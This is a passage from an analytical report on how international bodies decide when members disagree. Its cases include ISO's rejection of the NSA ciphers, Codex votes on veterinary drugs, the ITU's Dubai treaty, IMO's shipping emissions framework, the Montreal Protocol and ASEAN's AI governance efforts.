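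In Berlin, the draft had more than two-thirds of the votes, enough for the committee's leadership to declare consensus. But the editors would not say how they had chosen the number of rounds, or whether the NSA knew of unpublished attacks. The committee took their refusal as a sign of sustained opposition and asked for a third ballot, which went slightly worse for the NSA. In Wuhan, eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, four voted for another draft and four abstained. The parent committee later confirmed the cancellation.

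Ashur and Luykx took part in these discussions as critics of the proposal, and much of the public record comes from them. The two sides remembered it differently. A page from East Carolina University quotes Ashur, a Belgian delegate, as saying, "If you can't motivate your decisions, we can't trust you." It also quotes Neal Ziring of the NSA, who called Simon and Speck "good block ciphers with solid security" that academics had been analysing since 2014.

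Ziring may have been right. Nobody had published an attack on the full versions of the ciphers, and the committee said its decision was not a judgement on their security or quality. The minority enforced a rule that a powerful member must provide enough evidence for others to check its work. The members had failed to enforce that rule with Dual_EC_DRBG.

The refusal did not keep Simon and Speck out of every ISO standard. In November 2018, seven months after the Wuhan vote, ISO published two standards for using them in radio-frequency identification (RFID), the technology in many electronic tags. The NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* describes these as standards for the radio link between tag and reader. They belong to a series from a different ISO/IEC subcommittee. Given how long the process takes, work on them must have begun well before the cancellation. A proposer that fails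 in one committee can still succeed in another, at least for a narrower use.

### UN talks on cyberspace

The members of SC 27 could ask for more data about a cipher. Diplomats negotiating how states should behave in cyberspace disagree about what the law is and what it ought to be, and they have had no similar test to settle those disagreements.

The UN first convened a group of governmental experts on the subject in 2004. It took until 2015 for one of these groups to agree on 11 voluntary norms, which the General Assembly then endorsed. Under these norms, for example, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful acts online, and should not attack critical infrastructure or the teams that respond to computer emergencies. They should also help one another on request and report software vulnerabilities responsibly.

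The next group, in 2016 and 2017, ended in deadlock over self-defence and international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war. According to *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, the General Assembly responded in 2018 by setting up two competing processes. Russia sponsored a working group open to every UN member, and the United States backed another group of selected experts.

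In 2021 both processes reaffirmed the 11 norms of 2015, though they could easily have produced two different sets, and the United States and Russia avoided a lasting split. A second open working group began work that year and adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025 (Meyer 2026, *Global Cyber Security*). The report created a single permanent forum, which diplomats call the Global Mechanism.

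The new forum still takes all its decisions by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. At the opening session in March 2026, Russia complained about how the first chair was selected but did not oppose her appointment. At the first substantive meeting in July, Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The norms remain voluntary.

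The column in The Indian Express concludes from this history that consensus norms are possible only when the main adversaries take part, and that a decade-long process cannot keep up with AI. The second point is hard to dispute. The deadlock of 2017 shows that the adversaries' participation is not enough, though it may be necessary. The column also argues that norms without enforcement build habits of consultation and a common language. That is plausible, and the survival of the 2015 text through a period of open rivalry supports it, but that survival does not show that any state has refrained from a cyberattack because of the norms.

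### Autonomous weapons

Russia took nearly the opposite position on binding rules in the talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. The 128 parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus and have discussed these weapons for more than a decade. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings at the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief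 welcomed this as a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

### What decides the outcome

In these forums, refusal to agree blocked action, weakened the outcome, led a smaller group to act in parallel, or defeated a proposal that did not deserve to pass.

A proposal is most likely to stay blocked if the holdout can do without an agreement and the other members cannot achieve much without the holdout. Both conditions held in the 2017 cyber talks. A statement on how the law of war applies to cyberattacks has limited value if some of the states most capable of launching them reject it. The 2015 norms remained in place, which limited the damage, but a body that had not yet agreed on anything would have had nothing to fall back on.

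Members can dilute a text to reach consensus if both the holdout and the majority prefer a weak text to none, and if negotiators can soften one part without making the rest meaningless. At the review conference on autonomous weapons, they softened the text's legal force. Before the conference, a group of government experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument without settling its legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Governments can present such a compromise as a step towards binding rules, but the states that oppose those rules will still have a veto in two years' time. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told reporters that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse", according to *ΟΗΕ* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom.

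Parallel action works best if the willing members control enough of the activity to make a difference by themselves. The export controls met this condition unusually well, because companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States make most of the world's advanced chip-making tools, so Russia's absence mattered little. The governments could also act under national law, draw on a shared technical discussion and offer others a benefit through the US licence exception.

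It would be hard to regulate autonomous weapons without the states that refuse to agree. InfoCom reports that some observers want states to prepare for a process outside the consensus forum. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a precedent. Governments negotiated it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons after that convention failed to produce a ban, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined the treaty. Frontier AI would present the same difficulty. A group of states could adopt a common safety test on its own, but unless it included the main developers' home countries, it would have no power to restrict the models it tested.

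Stopping a bad proposal depends on expertise and on putting the burden of proof on the proposer. The cryptographers in SC 27 could check the NSA's figures for themselves. Refusing also did little harm, because the standard already contained two other lightweight ciphers. The voting rule allowed eight suspicious delegations, but not one alone, to stop the project. Under a simple majority, the NSA would have won all three ballots.

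The objectors also had to give reasons for their negative votes, and they asked for something specific that the NSA could have supplied. That made it possible to tell a serious objection from a tactical one. Nobody outside Wassenaar can make that distinction for the proposals that failed there. The chair's statement on 2025 lists the changes that members agreed on but no objections.

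## Does voting work better than consensus when members are split?

Under majority voting, Russia could not have vetoed new controls at Wassenaar, but it could still have refused to apply them. Codex Alimentarius, ITU and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, all allow votes when members cannot agree. Each has voted on questions that split its members, and the governments that lost or feared losing found ways to avoid the result.

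### Growth hormones and ractopamine at Codex

Codex sets limits on the residues that veterinary drugs may leave in food. A panel of independent scientists, the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), assesses each drug and recommends a limit. The draft limit then goes through an eight-step procedure, and member governments make the final decision at Step 8.

In July 1995, limits for five growth hormones used in beef cattle reached that last step. JECFA had concluded in the late 1980s that the residues were unlikely to harm consumers if farmers used the hormones properly. The United States and other beef exporters wanted to adopt the limits at once. The EU, where the hormones had been banned since 1988, wanted to wait for its conference on the subject later that year. Delegates also disagreed about whether to decide on the scientific evidence alone or also consider other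 concerns.

Spain, speaking for the EU's members, moved to adjourn the debate. Most of Europe voted in favour, along with India, Russia, Kenya and a few others, according to the roll call in the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report of the session. The motion failed, with 31 countries voting against it, including the United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil, China and Japan. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, in which members adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions.

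The EU's members made the same motion to adjourn on bovine somatotropin, a hormone that raises cows' milk production, and this time they won by two votes. Hungary, Iran, Lebanon and South Korea had opposed the first adjournment but supported the second, while Britain, Iraq and Kenya did the reverse. The majorities were so thin that a few changed votes decided which drug got an international standard.

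| Year | Question | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Adjourn the debate on growth hormones | 28 | 31 | Failed |
| 1995 | Adopt the growth hormone limits | 33 | 29 | Passed |
| 1995 | Adjourn the debate on bovine somatotropin | 33 | 31 | Passed |
| 2012 | Use secret ballots on ractopamine | 92 | 41 | Passed |
| 2012 | Proceed to a vote on the ractopamine limits | 68 | 64 | Passed |
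| 2012 | Adopt the ractopamine limits | 69 | 67 | Passed |

The European Community's observer complained that the secret ballot cast doubt on the value of Codex standards and said the Community would rethink its participation. Several EU governments immediately distanced themselves from that remark. The Community did not withdraw, and in 2003 it became a full member of Codex.

In a written answer in October 1995, a British minister pointed out that Codex limits did not bind members (Hansard, 1995). EU agriculture ministers later kept the EU's hormone ban and added stricter checks and penalties. The Independent reported that Britain alone argued for letting farmers use the hormones, citing a scientific panel that had found them safe under prescribed conditions.

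Ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, led to an even closer vote. JECFA had reviewed it several times and stood by its recommended limits, though the American Institute in Taiwan (2012), which represents US interests there, noted that people in China who ate a lot of lung might need a separate limit for that tissue. But according to the European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), the EU's own food safety agency had found too little data to propose any limit and could not rule out a risk to health. One of the agency's objections was that the key study of the drug's effects on the human heart had only six volunteers.

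The limits had been at Step 8 for two years when members met in Rome in July 2012. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) says that Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for a secret ballot, though it had objected to the one held in 1995. Members adopted the limits by 69 to 67, so the vote would have tied if one yes voter had switched sides. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* adds that seven members abstained.

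The United States, Brazil and Canada gained most from the result, since their farmers used ractopamine and exported the meat. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explains that a Codex limit made it easier for exporters to challenge importers such as China and the EU. But the EU and eight other countries entered reservations. In October, the Council of the EU (2012) regretted that a standard had passed by "merely two votes". Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reported that the EU kept its bans on using such growth promoters and on importing meat from treated animals.

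The US delegation, which was on the winning side, welcomed the ractopamine limits but said that voting on standards should be a rare exception. Votes are usually rare: at the same session, members adopted more than 270 limits for pesticides and over 150 provisions on food additives, and the US report mentions a vote only on ractopamine. Members vote only on the few disputes they have failed to settle by negotiation, so the fact that the losers did not comply does not show that voting caused them to refuse. The EU is very unlikely to have dropped its ban if the talks had continued.

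Voting may still have changed how members behave before a vote. Burkard (2017), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, describes early Codex as a club of senior food safety officials who worked by consensus. He argues that majority voting became more common after 1995, when world trade law gave Codex standards more weight and members began to see each standard as a possible source of trade disputes. By 2012, the EU and others were opposing even a scientific assessment of zilpaterol, another growth promoter, arguing that the EU would block consensus on any limit. Codex ordered the assessment anyway. The Codex Alimentarius Commission (2022) voted to advance the zilpaterol limits but voted against skipping the remaining steps. It adopted the limits in 2023 after another vote.

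The 1995 adjournment also lasted far longer than its wording implied. Members postponed the draft standard on bovine somatotropin until their next session, where EU governments won another vote to suspend it until more scientific work was done. By 2015, the draft had spent 20 years at the last step. Members again failed to agree that year, after JECFA had completed its third assessment, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015).

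### ITU's treaty conference in Dubai

The members that lost votes in Codex stayed in the organisation but ignored two of its standards. When ITU's members split in 2012, dozens of governments declined to sign the new treaty, which left the membership with two sets of rules.

Delegations from 151 countries met in Dubai that December to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how countries connect their networks and settle the charges. Some governments wanted to extend the treaty to internet traffic, but the United States, the EU and others opposed this. Near the end, the chair asked for a "sense of the room" on a resolution about the internet and then treated it as adopted. The resolution was not part of the treaty, but its opponents took the episode as a sign of what the majority wanted.

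In a formal vote the following day, delegations decided by 77 to 33 that countries had a right to non-discriminatory access to international networks. Intellectual Property Watch's *WCIT split after split vote on internet governance resolution* (2012) reported that the vote ended the debate and any chance of a treaty that everyone would sign. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 signed and 55 did not. The 55 included the United States, Japan and EU countries, but also Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia. The final text did not mention the internet, but the governments that refused argued that some of its articles could still affect the internet, according to Digital Watch's *International telecommunication regulations (WATTC-88)*.

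Not all of the 55 had rejected the treaty. Many delegations said they wanted to consult their capitals first, which ITU pointed out is normal for treaties negotiated elsewhere. A country could still join later. The new treaty would apply from January 2015, but only between countries that had joined it. Until a country joined, the 1988 treaty would govern its dealings with all others.

This arrangement made the majority much less powerful than it looked. If all 89 signatories became parties and nobody else did, the new treaty would cover 62% of the 144 countries but only 38% of the pairs among them. A call between France and Brazil, for example, would fall under the old rules even though Brazil had signed. By not signing, the 55 also gave up provisions that few people had disputed, such as clearer prices for mobile roaming, better access for people with disabilities, and less electronic waste.

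These governments lost little by refusing. Their networks still worked, the old treaty still protected them, and companies based in their countries ran much of the internet. They gave up some useful provisions to avoid a rule they considered dangerous, and the majority had nothing to offer or threaten that would have changed their minds.

### How tacit acceptance works

IMO has a procedure that makes it harder for a minority to stay out by doing nothing. Most of its environmental rules are in annexes to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Governments can amend an annex in four steps.

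1. The Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC), which is open to all IMO members, approves a draft. The secretariat then circulates it for at least six months.
2. The countries that are parties to the annex adopt the amendment by two-thirds of those present and voting. They also set a deadline for objections, at least ten months away.
3. The amendment counts as accepted at the deadline unless objections come from one-third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
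4. It enters into force six months later. A party that formally declares before then that it does not accept the amendment is exempt.

Rules can become binding in as little as 16 months after adoption. At its session in April and May 2026, IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee adopted tighter limits on air pollution from ships in the north-east Atlantic. The limits enter into force on 1 September 2027, according to *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (IMO, 2026).

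MARPOL also lets governments choose explicit acceptance when they adopt an amendment. The amendment then takes effect only after two-thirds of the parties, with at least half of the world's tonnage, have accepted it. Suppose an annex has 90 parties, of which 45 accept an amendment, 20 object and 25 do nothing. Under tacit acceptance, the amendment takes effect if the objectors' fleets are small enough, because fewer than 30 parties objected. Under explicit acceptance, it fails because fewer than 60 accepted. Before tacit acceptance, IMO had to wait for governments to accept amendments, and several to its 1960 treaty on safety at sea never came into force.

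The procedure combines a majority rule with an opt-out (a member's formal right to declare that it will not apply a rule). It is more effective at binding slow or indifferent governments than determined opponents, who can opt out by sending a letter. It also gives opponents a strong reason to act before a rule is adopted, because a government that does nothing afterwards is bound by it.

### The net-zero framework

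Shipping produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. IMO's members agreed in 2023 to aim for net zero by around 2050, and the net-zero framework was their main plan for getting there. The framework would have limited ships' emissions per unit of energy in their fuel, with the limits tightening between 2028 and 2035. A ship that missed its target would have had to buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on how far it fell short. The money would have gone into a fund to reward cleaner ships and help developing countries.

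A common rule appealed to much of the industry because of fuel costs. In Singapore in October 2026, sustainable methanol cost $48.47 per gigajoule, against $22.78 for conventional fuel oil, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026). A shipowner that switches alone pays about twice as much for fuel as its competitors, so shipowners face a Prisoners' Dilemma. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, backed the framework partly for this reason.

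In April 2025, MEPC approved the framework by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. That was 80% of the votes cast, well above the two-thirds needed for adoption. MEPC was supposed to adopt it at an extraordinary session in October. BIMCO (2025), a shipping association, described a schedule with no room for delay, in which tacit acceptance would bring the rules into force late in 2027, just before monitoring was due to begin on 1 January 2028.

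The United States opposed the charge and tried to change other governments' votes. Before the October session, it threatened tariffs and port taxes, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). It also threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the charge, according to an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV, *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). The day before the vote, President Trump called the charge a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping". Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Liberia, which has one of the world's largest ship registers, also opposed adoption.

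Opponents attacked the acceptance procedure as well as the charge. The draft resolution offered both tacit and explicit acceptance, according to the *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship register. Explicit acceptance would have let governments block the framework after adoption by not ratifying it. Bureau Veritas, a ship classification company, thought this dispute hardened the division among delegates.

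On the last day, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, a tactic the EU's members had also used at Codex. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 to 49. Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that 21 countries abstained, including Greece, Cyprus and Japan, and that some countries that voted for delay had supported the framework in April. DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025) noted that the adjournment also delayed unrelated pollution limits for the north-east Atlantic. Members adopted those limits at the next regular session.

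Not all 57 votes for delay were votes against the framework. Several undeclared countries probably preferred waiting to choosing between the United States and the EU. But supporters could not have been confident of a two-thirds majority, and a failed vote might have killed the framework. The rules favoured delay, since a simple majority could postpone a text that needed two-thirds to pass.

Under majority voting, the United States also had reason to threaten governments that had no dispute with it over shipping, because it needed their votes. Under a strict consensus rule, it could have blocked the framework by itself. Steinberg's point about power from outside the rules therefore applies to votes as well as to consensus. A secret ballot of the kind Codex used would make such threats harder to carry out, because nobody could tell which governments had defied them, but it would also stop citizens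 from finding out how their own government had voted.

When talks resumed in the spring of 2026, nearly 100 delegations spoke and the committee set up a working group that could consider new proposals. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, found the framework largely intact after the September round, despite attempts by the United States and oil producers to weaken it. But the November round ended without an agreed text, and several delegations now argued that MARPOL's annex on air pollution could not include mandatory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

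IMO had reserved 4 December for the postponed vote but used the day for further negotiation. Members approved the outline of a weaker package, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes. The package would replace the two sets of targets with a single set that later splits in two, without specifying when it splits or how strict the targets will be. It would also let companies that miss their targets invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and the first compliance period would start in 2030.

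IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports his argument that a divided membership would find it harder to agree on the guidelines, verification and certification that the rules would need. This argument is serious because governments that lost the vote would still register and inspect ships. But a year of seeking consensus produced a weaker outline and no adopted text, even though Carbon Brief found that most parties still supported the original framework. Tonga warned that the outline only postponed the main disputes, and Tuvalu threatened to go to the International Court of Justice.

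Members plan to negotiate the new text in April 2027. If they approve it, they could adopt it that October, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. That would be two years after the original date, and it would need the same two-thirds majority.

### The Montreal Protocol's double majority

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gives its members more power over a reluctant minority than Codex, ITU or IMO does. Under Article 2, the parties can adjust the timetable for chemicals that the treaty already controls. They must first make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, they can decide by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, as long as it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. The adjustment normally takes effect six months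 after the UN notifies the parties. It binds all of them without ratification, and a party can opt out only by leaving the treaty.

About 150 of the parties count as developing countries and about 50 do not. If all 200 voted, an adjustment would need 134 votes. The developing countries could supply these alone, so the second majority protects the richer countries from being outvoted on how much they must cut and when. The richer countries could not outvote the developing ones even without it, because all 50 together would still need 84 more votes, which is more than half of the 150.

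The original rule gave more weight to large users of the chemicals. It required two-thirds of the parties, representing at least half of the group's total consumption, which in practice meant the United States and Western Europe. The parties agreed in London in 1990 to replace it with the double majority, when they were trying to persuade China, India and other developing countries to join.

The parties have repeatedly used their power to adjust. The 1987 text required a 50% cut in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000 for developed countries, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. In 2007 they brought forward by ten years the main phase-out dates for the chemicals that had replaced CFCs, to 2020 for developed countries and 2030 for developing ones. They made all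 these changes by consensus, without using the voting rule.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol did not need to vote for several reasons. Manufacturers had found substitutes for many uses, and the large chemical companies expected to profit from selling them. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply with the original CFC controls, and a fund set up at the London meeting and paid for by richer countries covered their agreed extra costs. Countries that had trouble replacing a chemical for a particular use, such as asthma inhalers, could apply for an exemption, and technical experts would assess the request. The treaty also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined.

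The rule probably helped too. A government that knew it could lose a vote, and would be bound by the result, had more reason to bargain for money, time or an exemption than to hold out. But the parties have never had to use the rule for an adjustment, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the fund and the cheap substitutes. The rule would have been much less useful if half of the parties had expected to lose heavily from giving up CFCs.

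### When the minority goes along

A losing government is more likely to follow a majority if staying out would hurt it more than accepting the rule it dislikes. Under the Montreal Protocol, leaving meant losing access to the fund and facing trade restrictions. The EU could keep its hormone ban without losing its seat at Codex, and its governments faced pressure from American exporters and trade law but not from the vote. The countries that refused to sign in Dubai still had the 1988 treaty.

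Even a large majority may have little power if it lacks the members whose cooperation the rule depends on. The 80% that approved the shipping framework in April 2025 did not include the United States, which could threaten the others one by one. In Dubai, 62% of the delegations could not write rules for an internet that depended heavily on companies from the other 38%. A majority in each of the main camps is harder to assemble, but it leaves fewer powerful opponents.

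Whether voting works also depends on what members agreed to beforehand. The parties to the Montreal Protocol let a majority change the timetable for chemicals they had already agreed to control, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The majorities in Dubai and at IMO wanted to act on new subjects, the internet in Dubai and a global charge on emissions at IMO, and the minority could argue that it had never consented to decisions on them. Similarly, governments might let a majority decide how often developers must repeat an AI safety test that every government has accepted, but they would be much less likely to let it add a new category of dangerous ability without their consent.

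## What has ASEAN's consensus rule produced?

ASEAN's governments decide almost everything by consultation, so they avoid the contested votes that split Codex and IMO. They have agreed common rules for cosmetics and electrical goods this way, and several texts on AI since 2024. Their record is a demanding test of consensus because the eleven members range from Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world, to Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste, among the poorest in Asia.

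### The Charter

Article 20 of the *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007) makes consultation and consensus the "basic principle" of decision-making. If members cannot reach consensus, the ASEAN Summit, at which their heads of government meet, may decide how to settle the matter. In theory, the leaders could order a vote, but the Charter gives the Summit no voting rule of its own, so they would probably have to agree to that by consensus.

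Members must take all necessary measures to comply with the Charter, including passing domestic laws. The Summit decides how to respond to a serious breach. The Charter does not provide for fines, suspension or expulsion, and it does not exclude the accused government from the discussion.

Myanmar has tested this clause more than any other member. After the army seized power in February 2021, ASEAN's leaders met with the head of the junta and agreed on a five-point plan to end the violence, which the junta did not carry out. The other governments stopped inviting him to their summits and gave the 2026 chairmanship to the Philippines, although Myanmar was next in alphabetical order, but they did not suspend Myanmar. Fulcrum's *The Myanmar Crisis and the Challenge of Maintaining ASEAN Consensus* argues that ASEAN needs to spell out the limits of consensus, and that the need goes beyond this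 crisis.

Ordinary disputes can also reach ASEAN's leaders. The Secretary-General monitors whether governments comply with the findings of ASEAN's dispute procedures and reports to the leaders' Summit. A government harmed by non-compliance can take the matter to the Summit too, but ASEAN has no higher body to hear it.

Article 21 of the Charter makes one narrow exception for members that want to move faster. Under a "flexible participation" formula known as ASEAN Minus X, willing members can carry out a commitment first and the rest follow later. The formula applies only to economic commitments, and only where there is a consensus to use it, so any member can block its use. The governments that adopted their own export controls after Russia's vetoes at Wassenaar, by contrast, did not need Russia's permission. According to Fulcrum, suggestions for extending ASEAN's formula to other subjects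 have not succeeded.

ASEAN's funding rules also limit what it can do. All members contribute equally to the Secretariat in Jakarta, so Laos pays as much as Singapore, and the budget depends on what the poorest members are willing to pay.

### Cosmetics and electrical goods

In September 2003, the ten governments then in ASEAN signed an agreement to harmonise their rules on cosmetics. Its core is the ASEAN Cosmetic Directive, which closely follows the EU's cosmetics law of the time, including its lists of banned and restricted ingredients.

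Before the directive, a company that wanted to sell a face cream across the region had to register it in several countries and wait for each to approve it. Now the company notifies the regulator in each country, keeps a file of safety information for inspectors and takes responsibility for the product. Regulators check products already on sale, and several of them gave up the power to approve each product in advance.

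The directive was due to apply from January 2008. Some governments met that date and others took years longer (Indonesia applied it from 2011), but all ten eventually applied it. The region is still not a single market for cosmetics, because companies must notify each country separately and governments have kept some rules of their own. Indonesia, for instance, has given cosmetics companies until October 2026 to obtain halal certification or label their products as non-halal.

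As a first step on electrical goods, ASEAN members signed an arrangement in April 2002 to accept test reports and certificates from approved laboratories and certification bodies in other member states. For example, a Malaysian laboratory can test a rice cooker against Thailand's requirements, and the Thai regulator should not demand a second test. This saves money, but each country keeps its own requirements.

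In December 2005, members agreed on common essential requirements for safety, relying largely on IEC standards for the technical detail. They had until the end of 2010 to write this regime into national law. Several governments missed the deadline, and some had still not finished by the mid-2010s.

Even with these delays, the product schemes are among ASEAN's better results. Exporters wanted them because electronics are one of the region's largest exports and repeated testing is expensive. The cosmetics industry was also represented regionally by the ASEAN Cosmetics Association, which an annex to the Charter lists among the business organisations associated with ASEAN (ASEAN, 2007).

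Borrowing the texts from the EU and IEC made agreement easier. Members did not have to argue over whether Thailand's test or Indonesia's should become the regional one, which removed much of the conflict over which countries would gain or lose. Agreeing also carried little political risk, because few voters care which preservatives a government allows in shampoo. It is less clear how much trade the schemes created, since the region's exports were growing anyway.

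### The haze agreement

Farmers and plantation companies in Indonesia often clear land by burning it. Fires on drained peat can smoulder for weeks, and in bad years the smoke covers Singapore and much of Malaysia. After severe fires in 1997 and 1998, ASEAN's members negotiated the Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution and signed it in June 2002. It obliges them to prevent and monitor fires, answer requests for information from affected countries, and pass the laws needed to carry it out.

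The treaty needed only six ratifications. It took effect in November 2003, binding the countries that received most of the foreign smoke but not Indonesia, the main source. Indonesia was the last of the ten ASEAN members to ratify, and its parliament did not approve the treaty until September 2014, more than twelve years after the signing.

Even after ratification, the fires of 2015 caused some of the worst haze on record, and severe haze returned in 2019. The treaty leaves disputes to consultation and negotiation, and provides no court or penalties. In 2014, Singapore passed its own law, which lets it fine companies, including foreign ones, whose fires pollute its air. However, it is hard to obtain evidence or reach offenders in another country.

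Stopping the fires is expensive for Indonesia, which has to police remote land, restore drained peat and confront plantation owners and local officials, while its neighbours get part of the benefit. Copying a foreign standard would have done little to change who had to pay. Indonesia is not solely to blame for the fires, however. Malaysian and Singaporean investors own some of the plantations, and Indonesia's own people breathe the worst of the smoke.

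The haze treaty and the two product agreements were all legally binding, so their legal status cannot explain why they turned out differently. A government that was slow to adopt the cosmetics directive mainly hurt its own companies and consumers. Indonesia's delay on haze also hurt its neighbours, who could not penalise it and had little to offer in return.

### The AI guides

ASEAN's digital ministers released the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024, after a meeting in Singapore. VOV World describes it as a practical guide for organisations that design, develop or deploy "traditional" AI for commercial purposes. It does not cover military or dual-use applications. The guide advises companies to assign responsibility for AI within the organisation, decide how much human control each use needs, and manage risks throughout a system's life. It also makes recommendations to governments.

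Here too, ASEAN borrowed, basing much of the guide on a framework that Singapore had already published for its own companies. ASEAN's Secretary-General calls the guide a "baseline standard" in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (Kao, 2026). That is the official view, but the guide consists mostly of principles and advice, so a laboratory could not use it to pass or fail a model.

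A supplement on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content, followed in 2025. It contains policy recommendations on topics including incident reporting, testing, security and ways of showing where content came from. ASEAN also produced a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030, with practical steps for governments.

The roadmap's status is less certain. Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025), in *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way*, wrote that ASEAN had released it in March 2025 but had not yet endorsed or implemented it. Kao later said that ASEAN had approved it in 2025. Both accounts may be right, since the first covers events only up to June 2025.

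The two guides are voluntary and have no compliance clause. They also have no budget or secretariat of their own. A working group on AI, led by Singapore and answerable to senior digital officials, coordinates ASEAN's work in this area. ASEAN's protocol on settling disputes (ASEAN, 2014) defines an "ASEAN instrument" as a written agreement that creates rights and obligations under international law. A voluntary guide creates neither, so a government could not use the protocol to bring a case against a neighbour that ignored one.

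### The AI Safety Network

On 26 October 2025, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on establishing an AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE) at the Kuala Lumpur summit, where they also admitted Timor-Leste as the eleventh member. The declaration's opening refers to members' shared interest in "unlocking the significant potential" of AI while mitigating its risks (ASEAN, 2025).

Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN in 2025, had made the ASEAN AI Safety Network one of its economic priorities, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). The network is supposed to share knowledge, coordinate research, train officials and help governments develop safeguards. It will support the existing digital officials and their AI working group. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes the network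 as voluntary and non-binding, and says it will work with governments, universities, companies and civil society groups.

The declaration left the digital ministers to work out how the network would operate and who would pay for it. Malaysia was to bring them a formal proposal. In January 2026, the ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia's digital minister announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026).

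Nearly nine months after the leaders adopted the declaration, the network did not yet formally exist. Kao told a meeting in Shanghai on 18 July 2026 that ASEAN would establish it "within this year" and gave no budget. A nine-month wait is not especially long for a new international office, but frontier models change a good deal in that time.

The network cannot inspect companies or demand information, so its influence will depend on its staff and on what governments choose to share. Malaysia's role as host may help by giving its government a particular interest in making the network work, but it may also leave the network dependent on Malaysian money and attention.

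### The Digital Economy Framework Agreement

ASEAN's trade officials were meanwhile negotiating an agreement with more legal force, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA). It covers subjects including digital trade, electronic payments, data protection, cybersecurity and AI. Talks began in September 2023. ASEAN (2026) announced on 30 May 2026 that officials had settled the last open issues in Manila, three weeks after ministers told them to.

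ASEAN members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026. The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* describes it as the group's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. Singapore's trade ministry says it will enter into force 180 days after signing, which would be 13 May 2027.

Even with a single start date, national procedures could cause the agreement to take effect at different times across member states. Before the talks ended, a Philippine trade official said that the agreement would go through domestic approval in member states and that the Philippines would have to ratify it, according to BusinessWorld. Some governments may also have to change their laws. Technology lawyer Ying Wang describes the agreement's near-term value as "a compass rather than a switch" in The Business Times' *What is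 Asean's Defa, and what is in it for Singapore businesses?*.

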